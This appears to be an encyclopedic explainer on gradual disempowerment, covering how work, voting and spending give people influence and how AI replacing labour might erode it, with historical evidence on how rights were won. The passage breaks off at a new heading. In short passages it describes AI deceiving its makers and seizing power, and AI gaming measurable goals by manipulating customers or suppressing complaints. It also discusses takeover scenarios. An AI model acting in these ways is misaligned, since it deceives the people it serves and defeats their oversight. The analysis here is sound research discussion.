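# Human influence through work, voting and consumer choice as AI replaces human labour

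## How do work, votes and spending give people influence?

Ordinary people influence governments and markets partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because states and firms need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. Some researchers argue that artificial intelligence (AI) could weaken both kinds of influence by taking over human work. They call the outcome gradual disempowerment, a lasting loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture that comes from many small replacements of people by AI, without a sudden takeover.

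About 4,000 nurses at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston belong to one union, and in July 2026 they went on strike for a day. The hospital had contracted temporary nurses for five days, so it kept the regular nurses out for another four. In September the nurses authorised an open-ended strike, and in October they voted down what the hospital called its final offer. The two sides reached a tentative deal late on 11 November, the night before the strike was due to start, according to ABC News' *Indefinite strike averted* (2026). The nurses have since approved the contract, as their union announced in *Brigham Nurses Ratify New MNA Contract Providing Key Improvements that Benefit Patients* (Massachusetts Nurses Association, 2026). The timing suggests that the threat of a strike influenced the hospital, though after so many months of talks other pressures probably did too.

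A nurse in that hospital can also take a job across town, vote against the governor, or stop buying from a shop she dislikes. These are all forms of explicit control, meaning influence that people exert on purpose.

A nurse has influence even when she isn't trying to use it. Her hospital cannot keep its wards open without nurses, so it has to set pay and shifts that enough of them will accept, even if no one has complained. The government taxes her wages, which gives it a stake in her staying healthy and employed. Her supermarket stocks what people like her tend to buy. Implicit control is the influence people have, whether or not they try to use it, because institutions cannot function without their work, taxes or cooperation.

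Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make this distinction central to *Gradual Disempowerment*, the paper that gave the argument its name. They suspect that implicit control matters more, and add that its importance is hard to see because nobody has ever lived without it. For the same reason, nobody has measured how much influence people would keep in a society that ran without human workers, so the paper's emphasis on implicit control is an inference.

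### Work

Under the definition that the International Court of Justice (2026) uses, a strike is a deliberate, temporary stoppage or slowdown by workers to press or resist demands or to express a grievance. Strikes work through bargaining power, the ability to get concessions because refusing to take part would harm the other side.

How much a strike costs an employer depends on the alternatives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that closing a ward would cost a hospital $100,000 a day, but agency nurses could keep it open for an extra $30,000. A strike would then cost the hospital $30,000 a day instead of $100,000, which limits what the nurses can win by threatening one. The nurses lose their wages during a strike, so the outcome also depends on which side can hold out longer. Because replacements weaken the threat of a strike, it is unsurprising that the Boston union's demands included limits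 on temporary nurses.

The same reasoning applies to machines as to agency nurses. A machine is a substitute for a worker if it does the worker's job, and a complement if it makes the worker's job more valuable. The same machine can be both, as the electronic calculator was a substitute for clerks who did sums by hand and a complement to engineers, who still had to know which sums to do. Substitutes tend to weaken a worker's bargaining power, while complements can strengthen it, because the employer would lose more if the worker left.

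Being hard to replace is not enough to give workers influence. *Introduction to Power Resources*, a guide for trade unionists from the German political foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, distinguishes the power workers get from their position in production from the power they get by organising. Dockworkers have the first kind, because when they refuse to unload ships, delays spread through the whole supply chain. To illustrate the second, the guide describes a union of 220 mechanics in Peru's aviation industry who had gone more than ten years without a raise. Their leaders spent two years preparing them in small meetings at workplaces and in homes. The company responded with threats, dismissals and an offer of $6,000 to each worker. Every member voted to strike, and hours before the deadline the company conceded raises of 50% and more. The mechanics had presumably been about as hard to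 replace during the years without a raise, so the preparation seems to explain much of their success. The guide is meant to encourage unions and mostly picks victories, so its cases show that such wins are possible but not how common they are.

Workers can influence an employer by quitting, even if they don't organise. When a nurse leaves, the hospital has to pay to find and train a replacement, and if many leave, it has to raise pay or improve conditions. But this influence depends on what other jobs workers can get, so someone no other employer wants gains little from being free to leave.

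Workers can also stay in the job and refuse a particular order. A nurse might decline to discharge a patient she thinks is too ill to go home. Refusal matters most when the employer is the state, because governments act through police officers, soldiers, tax inspectors and clerks. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces, and that those people can question or ignore orders. Lower-level officials also have some discretion in applying the law, which makes it milder in some cases and harsher in others. Refusal and discretion can restrain governments, but not reliably, and security forces have carried out many terrible orders.

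### The vote

Elections let people choose their rulers and later remove them. A single vote almost never decides the result, so voters' influence depends on how many of them vote the same way. Politicians who expect to seek re-election have a reason not to anger large groups of voters, even between elections.

Unlike influence through work and spending, the formal weight of a person's vote does not depend on what she earns or whether anybody needs her labour, so a retired nurse's vote counts as much as a working nurse's.

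An election changes little until people carry out the winners' policies. A new law on hospital staffing, for example, requires inspectors to enforce it, judges to settle disputes, and taxpayers to fund both. Kulveit and colleagues, drawing on the political scientist Margaret Levi, stress that even keeping order and collecting taxes depend more on widespread voluntary compliance than on constant force. States also need workers and soldiers. On this view, even dictators must keep some popular support, or at least acquiescence, and the possibility of an uprising or a coup restrains them.

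### Spending

Firms make what they can sell, so customers' spending guides production. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate this with coffee. A person in a rich city can rely on finding a cup for sale, although no single authority arranged it. Farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas all contributed, most of them to earn money. Customers can also influence what farmers grow without contacting them. If enough customers switch to tea, cafés order fewer beans, the price of beans falls and some growers turn to another crop.

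The customer can take part because she has money, which most people of working age get mainly from work. The Boston nurse buys coffee with wages the hospital pays her for treating patients, some of whom may work in cafés or warehouses. People in this chain are both workers and customers, and the work they do for others funds what they choose to buy. Monopolies, harm to third parties and government intervention distort real markets. Kulveit and colleagues note that the coffee trade has such problems too, and they call this picture simplified.

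Choosing a product is a deliberate act, and so a form of explicit control. People sometimes use it with a wider aim, when they boycott a company, buy goods that match their values or donate to a cause. Most shopping has no such aim. Someone buying a coffee isn't trying to influence the world's agriculture, but she does so slightly because the café depends on her custom. According to the paper, this unplanned influence is far larger than the deliberate kind.

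To show how much of the economy depends on people, the paper used two rounded figures for the United States: about 60% of income goes to labour, and consumers buy about 70% of output. The first is the labour share, the fraction of national income that people receive for work rather than for owning capital such as buildings, machines and shares. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share of output has declined since 1947* (2017) calculates it by dividing workers' compensation over a period by output in the same period. An economy that produces $100 of goods and services and pays workers $60 has a labour share of 60%.

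The two percentages measure the same economy, one by who earns the money and the other by who spends it, so they should not be added together. Both are also approximate. Consumer spending includes imports, which are other countries' output. To calculate the labour share, statisticians have to decide how much of a self-employed plumber's income is pay for work and how much is a return on the van and tools. Kulveit and colleagues call the 60% figure "remarkably stable" over more than a century. But Giandrea and Sprague write in *Estimating the U.S. labor share* that economists once believed in that stability, but the share fell in the second half of the twentieth century and into the twenty-first. The size of the fall is also disputed. DiSalvo and York argue in *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income* that the official series they examined overstates it.

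Even exact figures would measure flows of money, and money is only a rough guide to control. The labour share counts a chief executive's salary along with a cleaner's wage, and it counts a nurse's pay whether or not she has any say in how the hospital runs. The figures do support the more modest claim that American firms as a group could not currently do without human workers or customers.

### How the channels support one another

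Wages are the most obvious link. The nurse's pay covers her shopping, taxes and union dues, so losing it would weaken her as a customer and taxpayer as well as a worker. The link is partial because people also spend pensions, benefits and savings, though much of that money began as wages or taxes on wages.

Workplaces also organise voters by bringing together people who share interests and see each other every day, and unions give those people practice in meeting, arguing and voting. The Boston nurses voted three times in the autumn of 2026 alone, to authorise a strike, reject an offer and accept a contract. In Verfassungsblog's *Democracy and Work* (2025), the legal scholars Alan Bogg and Cynthia Estlund argue that unions, collective bargaining and the right to strike helped to shore up political democracy in North America and Europe during the twentieth century. In their account, workers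 accepted their managers' authority in return for economic security, a fairer share of resources and a measure of civic respect. Bogg and Estlund add that this arrangement began to weaken in the 1970s, and that only 6% of private-sector workers in the United States now belong to a union. They link the decline to rising inequality and "perhaps" to the growth of ethno-nationalist politics among working-class voters. Their short essay does not test its argument, so the historical link between unions and stable democracy remains plausible but unproven here.

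Voting can also support strikes, because elected governments write the rules for them. The Boston nurses had to give ten days' notice before walking out (The Harvard Crimson, 2026, *Brigham and Women's Nurses Postpone Indefinite Strike to Vote on Proposed Contract*). In many countries the law also protects strikers. In May 2026 the International Court of Justice found, by ten votes to four, that a 1948 treaty on freedom of association covers the right to strike, although its text never mentions strikes. Among the dissenting judges, Peter Tomka argued that the majority had stretched the treaty beyond what states had agreed, and Xue Hanqin saw the ruling as human rights advocacy, not treaty interpretation (Mishra, 2026, *Right to strike protected under key labour treaty, says UN World Court*). The opinion is not binding, and it leaves open what the right includes. The treaty lets governments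 withhold its guarantees from the police and the armed forces, the workers whose refusal a government has most reason to fear. It has 158 member countries, and the United States is not one of them (Quell, 2026, *International Court of Justice says workers' right to strike is protected*).

The same links can also reduce ordinary people's influence. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of the tobacco industry, which for decades used its money to shape government policy and public attitudes to smoking.

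### Unequal influence

People have never had equal influence through work, votes or spending. Consumers influence production in proportion to what they spend, so a household that spends $300,000 a year has about ten times the influence of one that spends $30,000, and a hungry person without money adds nothing to market demand for food. Bargaining power at work varies just as widely. A crane operator in a busy port has far more of it than a cleaner whom the employer can replace within days.

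Votes give equal influence only to people who are allowed to vote, and many workers never were. For most of history, those excluded included nearly all women, the subjects of colonial empires, and enslaved people, whose owners needed their labour and took it by force. Some workers still cannot vote where they work. A nurse in Boston who is not an American citizen, for example, pays taxes and can join a strike but cannot vote for president or Congress.

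Kulveit and colleagues call present governments and markets "fairly aligned" with what people want, meaning that these institutions satisfy human preferences to a fair degree. They leave aside whether the institutions are just. Any loss of influence would therefore start from very different levels for different people.

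## Why might AI take that influence away?

If institutions treat people well partly because they need them, replacing people with AI would give those institutions less reason to do so. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues developed this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*, which they posted in January 2025. A version was published at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. They use "existential" to cover a permanent loss of control over the future as well as extinction. CBS News covered the idea in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026).

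Most earlier work on AI catastrophe dealt with failures of alignment, in which an AI system doesn't do what the people it serves want. In a typical scenario, the system deceives its makers and takes power. Kulveit and colleagues describe a world in which AI systems largely follow instructions, but most people still lose influence because the firms and governments giving the instructions no longer depend on those people.

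### The six claims

Kulveit and colleagues make six claims, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

1. Economies, governments and other large systems serve human interests reasonably well at present. One test is to compare what governments and firms do with what people say they want, separately for rich and poor. Over the long run people have become richer and live longer, which supports the claim, though the same systems also produce wars and pollution.
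2. Votes, consumer demand and reliance on human labour and thought all help to keep these systems serving people. Researchers would need to separate the effect of reliance from the effect of votes, for example by comparing states with similar constitutions that depend to different degrees on their citizens' work and taxes. The paper itself points to oil-rich states.
3. Systems that rely more on AI and less on people will serve people less well. Good evidence would follow one institution over time, such as a benefits office before and after it automates its decisions, and check whether complaints still change anything.
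4. AI will win important roles from people, partly because it pursues its instructions more ruthlessly, and this may push systems further from human interests. Data on costs, hiring and market share can show who wins. To learn about ruthlessness, someone would have to watch what happens to staff and customers when software takes over a sales target from a human manager.
5. If one system stops serving people, others become more likely to do the same. A researcher could check whether falls in workers' income tend to come before laws that favour owners, and whether lobbying explains the link.
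6. People could lose their influence over all these systems for good, and in the extreme case die out. Nobody can observe permanence in advance, so the nearest evidence is how often groups that lost influence in the past recovered it, and how.

The argument depends heavily on the claim that people are protected because institutions rely on them. If institutions serve people mainly for other reasons, such as law or moral belief, AI could do nearly all the work without people losing much influence. The claim about competition explains why people would let the change happen, and the claim about spreading failure explains why they could not fall back on another institution.

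*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that workers will compete against teams of people and AI before they compete against AI alone. Such teams might win because they are faster or more capable, yet their work might express values that differ systematically from those of people working unaided. Important work would then drift away from human values even though people were still nominally doing it. Researchers could test for this drift now by giving the same task to people with and without an assistant. The study also cautions that deferring to an AI system is not in itself a problem, so counting how often people take its advice would show little about whether they are losing influence.

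*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and permanently lack any realistic way to restore it. Dependence on AI does not meet this standard by itself. A city may be unable to run its water supply without software, but its residents are not disempowered as long as they can elect a council that is able to replace the software.

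### Why firms would replace people

The paper names four pressures that would lead firms to hand work to AI, including firms whose managers would rather keep their staff.

One reason is competition, which could push companies to hand over decisions to AI as well as routine tasks. A company that lets AI set prices and choose suppliers may act faster and more accurately than a rival whose managers approve each decision. If so, the rival has to loosen its oversight or lose customers. A firm could end up with people who are formally in charge but rarely overrule the software. In an illustration from 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, a board tries to change direction against its AI's advice and the share price falls sharply because the AI had the better strategy. The first firms to adopt AI in this account succeed without losing control, so others copy them.

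AI is also cheap to copy. Training a nurse takes years and adds only one nurse, but once a company has trained an AI system, it can run another copy for little more than the cost of computing. A shortage of skilled workers now tends to raise their pay, because employers cannot quickly train more of them. If AI can do the work, employers could fill the shortage with copies, and the workers would lose that advantage.

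Another pressure comes from rules that burden human labour more than AI. Employers of people must pay minimum wages and payroll taxes and keep workplaces safe, and few comparable duties apply to software. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a clerk earns $50,000 and costs the employer another $10,000 in payroll tax and insurance. Replacing the clerk with software at $55,000 would save the employer $5,000, even though the software costs more than the clerk's wage. A legislature could remove this pressure by changing the tax code, which makes it the easiest of the four pressures to fix.

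People also lose influence, though more slowly, when investment in their skills falls. If students, employers and governments expect AI to do a job, they have less reason to pay for people to learn it. Fewer people then do the job well, which makes AI look better by comparison. The expectation could become partly true even if it was wrong at first.

Competition and copying displace people only where AI does the work about as well or much more cheaply. Taxes and neglected training can lead employers to replace people sooner. None of these pressures shows that AI will replace most workers rather than complement them. That depends on what the technology can do and what people will still pay other people to do.

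### The state

Governments depend on citizens for money, for force and for administration, and the paper considers what happens as AI weakens each kind of dependence.

If AI companies' profits replaced wages as the main source of tax, a government would have less incentive to keep its citizens healthy and employed, and more incentive to please the companies.

Soldiers and police officers sometimes refuse orders to suppress a protest, for example because they have relatives in the crowd. Replacing them with automated surveillance and weapons would remove these reasons for refusal. Protests would then be somewhat less effective, since they often work by making officials doubt that their own side will stay loyal.

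AI could take over drafting, interpreting and enforcing laws. This would remove the clerks and judges who now soften a harsh rule in a hard case. Laws might also become too complicated for a person to follow or challenge without an AI system's help. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, summarises the result as an effective bureaucratic state with no mechanisms for democratic participation.

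Kulveit and colleagues make this case without a mathematical model of when a government would choose to neglect or suppress its people. In *Gradual disempowerment, shell games and flinches*, Kulveit (2025) guessed that fewer than ten economists were taking the problem seriously. Sixteen months later, Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr (2026) modelled one step of the argument in *Automation and Repression*.

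In the model, workers decide whether to join a revolt. A worker who joins gives up her wage, *w*, and bears a cost, *c*. She gains a benefit, *b*, only if enough others join for the revolt to succeed. She joins if she thinks the chance of success is greater than (*w* + *c*)/*b*. With a wage of 40, a cost of 10 and a benefit of 100, she needs a chance above 50%. The benefit depends on the income that capital earns per worker. If automation cuts her wage to 20 and raises the benefit to 150, she needs a chance above 20%.

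Each firm ignores its own small effect on the risk of revolt, so firms together automate more than owners as a group would like. A state that acts for the owners can limit automation, spend on public goods that workers would lose by revolting, or repress the workers. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that repression costs a fixed share of output, because the state must maintain security forces however angry people are, while the cost of keeping workers content rises with automation. Suppose repression costs 10% of output. If keeping workers content costs 4% when machines do little of the work and 15% when they do most of it, the state will start by spending on public goods and later switch to repression. In the model, the economy tends towards repression in the long run unless the threat of revolt is very weak or repression is very expensive. This holds even when firms can create new kinds of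 work for people. In a version that begins with a democracy, owners eventually support a coup.

The model makes the reasoning easier to check, but it starts with a state that represents owners. Kulveit and colleagues have to explain how a government that answers to voters would come to behave like one, and the coup is only one way this could happen. Governments have also chosen differently in similar situations. Acemoglu and colleagues note that the Mexican state repressed miners who feared displacement, whereas the American authorities found new ways to compensate miners in the coal strikes of 1902 and 1943. However, the model leaves out automated policing. If that made repression cheaper, the state would use it sooner.

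### Culture

The paper treats culture as a third system that relies on people. Stories, customs and political ideas have so far spread through people, so those that ruined their followers tended to die out. AI can now write the stories and, increasingly, choose who sees them. A media company might use it to find whatever holds attention longest, and the resulting entertainment could change how people vote. Culture is the hardest part of the argument to test, because people have always disagreed about which cultural changes are harmful. Printing and television also changed what people wanted, and most people do not regard the result as a loss of control.

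### Why one failure might lead to another

Wealthy firms can lobby governments and pay for media, governments write the rules for firms, and public opinion affects both. People can use these links today to correct one institution through another, but Kulveit and colleagues expect a loss of human influence in one institution to spread to others through the same links. For example, if AI companies earn most of the income, they can spend more on shaping the law, and the law can then help them earn more.

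The three systems also share a cause of failure. Suppose each has a one in ten chance of ceasing to serve people. If the failures were unrelated, the chance of all three happening would be one in a thousand. If a single change, such as the end of reliance on human labour, caused all three, the chance could be as high as one in ten.

Kulveit says people who discuss the problem tend to shift the job of protecting human influence from one system to another. When someone points out that automation will reduce workers' economic power, others answer that the state will redistribute income. When someone points out that the state will depend less on its citizens, the answer is that democratic institutions or cultural values will constrain it. Kulveit grants that each answer is reasonable by itself, but each one puts more strain on a system that automation is also weakening.

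Redistribution is an example of this burden shifting. Suppose a nurse earns $80,000, pays $15,000 of it in tax and lives on the rest. Her hospital replaces her with machines, and the government taxes the hospital's owners and pays her $65,000 a year. She can buy exactly what she bought before, and cafés still want her custom. But the government now supports her instead of collecting $15,000 a year from her. If a later government halves the payment, she cannot strike or take another job, so she must rely on voting, protest and the courts. Meanwhile, the companies that pay the tax can threaten to cut investment or move abroad, and the government has to take those threats seriously.

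Redistribution would therefore replace her income but leave her dependent on a state that no longer needs her. That weakens her position, but the payments would not necessarily stop. Pensioners already live on transfers and are hard for politicians to ignore, although their countries still rely on other people's work. A guaranteed income would also give people time and money to organise. People in her position would have to rely more on political rights for influence than they do now, and it is unclear whether those rights would be enough.

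### Relative and absolute disempowerment

People could stay well off while controlling a shrinking fraction of resources and decisions, which is called relative disempowerment. Suppose everyone's income triples while the economy grows a hundredfold, with the rest of the growth coming from trade among AI-run companies. Families would have bigger homes and better medicine, but their share of all spending would fall to 3% of its former level, so firms would have little reason to pay attention to them when deciding what to build next.

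Absolute disempowerment means that people can no longer secure even their basic needs or freedoms. This would happen if automated companies outbid households for land and electricity until ordinary people could not afford rent or food, or if a government banned all opposition and nobody had the means to resist.

A relative loss of influence could become an absolute one through rising prices, because being three times richer helps little if land costs ten times as much. It is less clear whether a relative loss would be bad on its own. 80,000 Hours points out that some versions could look like a utopia, with people flourishing under benevolent AI management, and that humanity might one day choose such an arrangement. It worries that people would slide into a version few of them would endorse.

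### Earlier forms of the idea

Economists had described the route through prices several years earlier. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2018) ends with an openly speculative scenario in which humans do not or cannot own advanced AI systems. These systems form a second population that, like the human one, uses resources to maintain and reproduce itself. AI keeps getting better at producing goods and cheaper to reproduce, while human biology stays much the same. At first people gain, because goods become cheap and the materials AI needs, such as silicon, are of little direct use to them. Later the two populations compete for land and energy, and prices rise beyond what people can afford. The human population could then shrink without starvation if enough couples decided they could not afford children. The reasoning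 comes from Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that scarce resources limit population.

The computer scientists Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, tell a similar story about companies. In their fictional "production web", firms buy software that helps managers, then find that it can do the managers' jobs. Fully automated firms work faster and prefer to trade with one another. Firms that keep human workers fall behind and close. Eventually mining, construction, transport and manufacturing companies supply each other and need no human workers or customers. For years this looks like progress, with cheap products and generous severance pay. By the time people agree that the companies are using up farmland and drinking water, people depend on the companies too much to shut them down easily.

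Critch and Russell break the story into four steps. First, AI spreads while it is helping its users. Second, competition leads institutions to hand over control. Third, people fail to agree on when to slow down. Fourth, the closed loop removes the companies' commercial incentive to protect anyone. This comes close to the economic half of *Gradual Disempowerment*, with the failure of collective action as an explicit step. Critch and Russell cite fossil fuels as evidence that people can lose control of an industry they built. Governments find that industry hard to restrain because oil companies interfere with regulation. The comparison is imperfect, since oil companies still need human staff and customers.

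In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had already described a slow loss of control with a different cause. He argued that trial and error makes AI good at achieving goals that are easy to measure, and much worse at achieving what people care about. Police forces might use it to reduce reported crime by discouraging complaints, while companies might use it to raise profits by manipulating customers. People would notice that something was wrong but would reason too slowly to correct it. Christiano presents this as what happens if researchers fail at AI alignment. Kulveit and colleagues' central argument does not depend on that failure, since a company's AI could do exactly what the company wants while the company stops needing anyone else. However, their claim about ruthless pursuit of instructions overlaps with Christiano's, so the two accounts would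 be harder to tell apart in practice.

Bell and Korinek (2023) warn in *AI's Economic Peril* that AI may increase inequality, that inequality weakens democracy, and that a weakened democracy passes policies that increase inequality further. Their later summary, *AI's economic peril to democracy* (2024), traces the damage to the influence of elites, corruption, populism and public discontent. They add that a sudden loss of many jobs could speed up the cycle and leave ordinary citizens with permanently less political influence.

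In Bell and Korinek's account, unequal incomes cause the damage, so sharing the gains widely would remove much of the danger. Kulveit and colleagues think some of it would remain even if everyone received the same income, because people's cooperation would no longer be needed. This point is the largest addition in their 2025 paper. The paper also applied one explanation, the end of reliance on people, to the economy, the state and culture together, while earlier works had mostly dealt with one or two of them.

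### Steps the paper asserts

The paper assumes that institutions now serve people well enough to be worth protecting. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a 2026 essay, objects that the framework needs institutions responsive enough for people to correct their mistakes, and that if the paper has misjudged how responsive they are, everything that follows would have to be re-examined. If governments already ignore most citizens, people have less influence for AI to take away, and remedies that rely on those governments would be weaker than they look.

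Kulveit summarises the argument as follows: institutions serve people mostly because people are useful to them. But judges also protect people because the law requires it, and voters support strangers they will never need. If those motives are strong, people's influence might decline slowly or level off at a tolerable point. The paper does not estimate how far automation would have to go before institutions changed their behaviour.

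Another assumption is that AI keeps improving throughout, which *Why do we need social singularity?* finds, stated or implied, in several accounts of gradual disempowerment. Yet widespread job losses could slow that improvement by reducing demand for what AI companies sell, or by provoking voters into restricting those companies while votes still count. Critch and Russell at least list the failure to slow down as a separate step. That step deserves its own evidence, because people have sometimes restrained profitable industries, as they did with tobacco after decades of delay.

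AI researchers often reply that well-aligned AI would help people to solve the problem. Kulveit asks in response who that AI would be aligned with. A powerful company or government will probably build it, after years of weaker AI have already changed that institution's incentives. This is a good reason not to count on aligned AI to solve the problem, but it could still help, since companies also sell AI assistants to ordinary people, who might use them to follow legislation, negotiate or organise.

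The paper also does not establish whether control would end up with AI systems or with a small group of people who own them. When Kulveit and colleagues discussed the paper on the forum LessWrong, a reader asked for more concrete cases, and a co-author agreed that it had too little on how gradual disempowerment relates to a sudden AI takeover. That co-author was interested in the gradual process partly because it might make a takeover more likely. If it does, people could lose control abruptly, well before AI had replaced most of their work.

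## Did people gain rights because they were needed?

The argument for gradual disempowerment depends partly on a suggestion by Kulveit and colleagues that states extended political rights and paid for schools because they needed skilled workers, taxpayers and soldiers willing to fight. If people won their rights in some other way, those rights may be more secure than the argument implies.

Scholars have traced those rights to war, to the fear of revolution and to workers' control over coal. People's usefulness matters in all three explanations, but in different ways.

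### Taxes and soldiers

The sociologist Charles Tilly (1985), in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, compared European rulers to gangsters who sell protection against dangers they partly create. Rulers fought to hold off rivals, and paid for their wars by taxing the people they controlled and borrowing from merchants. People resisted, which forced rulers to offer real protection and accept limits on their own power. Labaree (2021), in *The State as Organized Crime*, lists some of the results: civilian control over armies, a large tax bureaucracy, and petitions and parliaments through which people could seek redress.

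Tilly borrows an example from the economic historian Frederic Lane. A prince spends 50 million pounds on defending his territory and controlling his subjects, collects 75 million in taxes, and keeps the remaining 25 million. To extend the example, suppose tax revolts push his costs up to 70 million, leaving him 5 million. He might then do better by calling an assembly. If the assembly grants him only 65 million, but people pay willingly and his costs fall back to 50 million, he keeps 15 million.

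Lords and other local magnates, not labourers, were best placed to strike such bargains. According to Tilly, every European government before the French Revolution ruled through these magnates, and kings needed their help. His account therefore explains limits on kings better than it explains votes for workers, which mostly came later. Tilly also warned that his essay contained "no evidence worthy of the name", because he meant it to set out an argument, not test it.

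The political scientist Boucoyannis disputes that parliaments arose from bargaining. She argues that they took root where rulers were strong enough to compel powerful subjects to take part, and failed where rulers were weak and their subjects could bargain hard. If that is right, a ruler's dependence on his subjects was not enough to produce a parliament and may have hindered one.

Tilly contrasted Europe with poorer countries that received weapons and military training from great powers in the twentieth century. Rulers in those countries could build armies without bargaining with their people, and the armies faced fewer restraints. Automated forces could likewise free a government from having to bargain with its people.

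### The threat of revolution

The economist Daron Acemoglu, who later co-wrote *Automation and Repression*, and the political scientist James Robinson asked why rich people who hold power would give the vote to poorer people who will use it to tax them. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), they answered that the rich feared a revolution.

Their 2006 book, *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, gives the simplest version of the model. In it, θ is the elite's share of national income, and µ is the share of output that a revolt would destroy. Without a revolt, everyone else receives 1 − θ. After a successful revolt, they take all that is left, 1 − µ. They therefore gain from revolting when θ > µ.

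Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the elite receives 60 of every 100 units of output and a revolt would destroy 50. Ordinary people have 40 now and would have the remaining 50 after a revolt, so they would gain by revolting. Now suppose automation raises the elite's share to 85, and automated security raises the loss from a revolt to 90. Ordinary people then have more to complain about, because they receive only 15, but a revolt would leave them with 10.

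If automation had raised only the elite's share, revolt would have become much more attractive, because it would still cost 15 while the elite's share would be 50. The outcome depends on whether the cost of revolting rises above the elite's share.

In the book, µ also stands loosely for how hard it is to organise a revolt, so security systems that stop people from gathering would raise it. But the simple model assumes that every revolt succeeds, and the book treats repression as a separate choice for the elite. The second set of numbers therefore goes beyond what the model was built to cover.

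Organising a revolt is difficult because everyone gains if it succeeds, including those who stayed at home while others took the risks. Organisers often address this by rewarding the people who take part. Acemoglu and Robinson cite the Viet Minh, the communist-led movement in Vietnam, which gave land to peasants who cooperated even though its leaders preferred collective farms.

The condition θ > µ can hold even if the elite needs nobody's labour. People have power in this model because they are dangerous to the elite, and they could be dangerous even if they were unemployed. Their usefulness matters mainly because it makes repression more harmful to the elite. The book argues that wealth in nineteenth-century Britain increasingly took the form of machinery and skills, which fighting could easily destroy. The elite could not attack its workforce without damaging its own income. An elite that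 owned automated factories would risk less of its income by using repression, as long as it could protect the machines.

### Why a vote is worth more than a payment

An elite frightened by crowds could hand out money, but once the crowds go home it has no reason to keep paying. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), which awarded Acemoglu, Robinson and their colleague Simon Johnson that year's economics prize, calls this a commitment problem, because people cannot rely on a promise that their rulers remain free to break.

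Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people can threaten a revolution in one year out of ten. The elite pays each household $2,000 in those years and nothing in the others. A household that accepts this year's payment can expect an average of only $200 a year from then on. If households get the vote instead, they can choose a government that pays them $2,000 every year. People who would revolt if offered only this year's payment might therefore accept the vote.

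In 1839 J. R. Stephens, a supporter of the Chartist movement for workers' votes, called universal suffrage "a knife and fork question, a bread and cheese question". In the chapter *Our Argument*, Acemoglu and Robinson argue that Stephens was right to demand the vote rather than food, because the vote could also help workers secure food in later years.

A later government can also take away the vote, but this is harder than stopping a payment. Once people can vote, they build parties and unions that they will fight to keep, and the majority may gain more control over the army. These protections sometimes fail, as in Argentina, which moved back and forth between democracy and dictatorship for most of the twentieth century.

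Surprisingly, the model implies that people have less need of the vote when they can threaten revolution more often. If they could do so in nine years out of ten, they could expect $1,800 a year without a vote, because the elite's promises to pay them would be believable. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe, introduced welfare programmes long before full democracy, while Britain and France extended the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) later published a correction to the formal proposition behind this result, and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) commented on that correction. The German example therefore supports the theory less strongly than the general point about broken promises does.

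### Evidence from voting reforms

British history fits the theory fairly well. Riots and protests came before the Reform Act of 1832, and the prime minister, Earl Grey, told Parliament that he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Grey opposed universal suffrage, and the act raised the electorate to 813,000 but left another 23 million people without a vote. In 1866 a recession and riots in Hyde Park put pressure on the next government, and a year later a second act increased the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.5 million.

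Acemoglu and Robinson also report that after the reforms, taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927, and the share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40% in 1870 to 100% in 1900. Wider voting rights were probably not the only cause, since the First World War also raised taxes.

Party rivalry is another possible explanation. The Conservative leader Benjamin Disraeli may have passed the 1867 act to win the new voters' support. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that the act added far more voters in towns, where his party was weak, than in the countryside, and that the Conservatives lost the next election. They also doubt that a change in values can explain the timing. Enlightenment ideas had spread across Europe by the early nineteenth century, but Sweden and Germany democratised much later than France and Britain.

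*Workers of the World, Unite!* provides a broader test by studying voting reforms in Europe between 1820 and 1938. A government's fear of revolution is hard to measure, so the study used revolutionary events in neighbouring countries as a substitute. This has the advantage that a country's own reform debates are unlikely to have caused a revolution there. The study found strong support for the idea that the threat of revolution led to wider voting rights. It also found some evidence that war triggered reform, which fits Tilly's emphasis on the need for soldiers.

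Unrest seems to have made reform more likely without guaranteeing it. After the 1848 uprisings in France and parts of Germany, for example, reforms followed in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands, according to Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*. But Democratic Audit cautions that many large demonstrations produced no obvious reform.

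### Coal workers

The political theorist Timothy Mitchell gives workers' usefulness a larger role. In *Carbon Democracy* (2011), he argues that coal helped workers in industrial countries win the right to vote and welfare. By the late nineteenth century, factories, railways and cities ran on coal. This coal came from a few mining regions and travelled along a few railway lines and through a few ports, so a fairly small number of miners, railwaymen and dockers could cut off a country's energy. Miners also worked underground in small groups, away from managers, which made organising easier.

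Oil gave workers fewer such opportunities. It needed fewer workers, and most of them worked above ground, where managers could watch them. Pumps and pipelines replaced many of the people who had moved coal, and tankers could change course if a strike closed a port. Mitchell argues that American planners encouraged western Europe to switch to oil after the Second World War partly to weaken the coal unions.

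Mitchell's account is about people who could stop the supply of something everyone needed, a much smaller group than all workers. Even their power had limits. When British unions called a general strike in support of the miners in 1926, the government had already stockpiled coal and organised volunteers to run transport. The unions called off the strike after nine days, and the miners eventually went back to work on the owners' terms. Coal also cannot explain the earliest reforms, and countries such as the Soviet Union mined enormous amounts of it without becoming democratic. Mitchell's argument best explains why some workers gained more influence than others.

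### Needed people who had few rights

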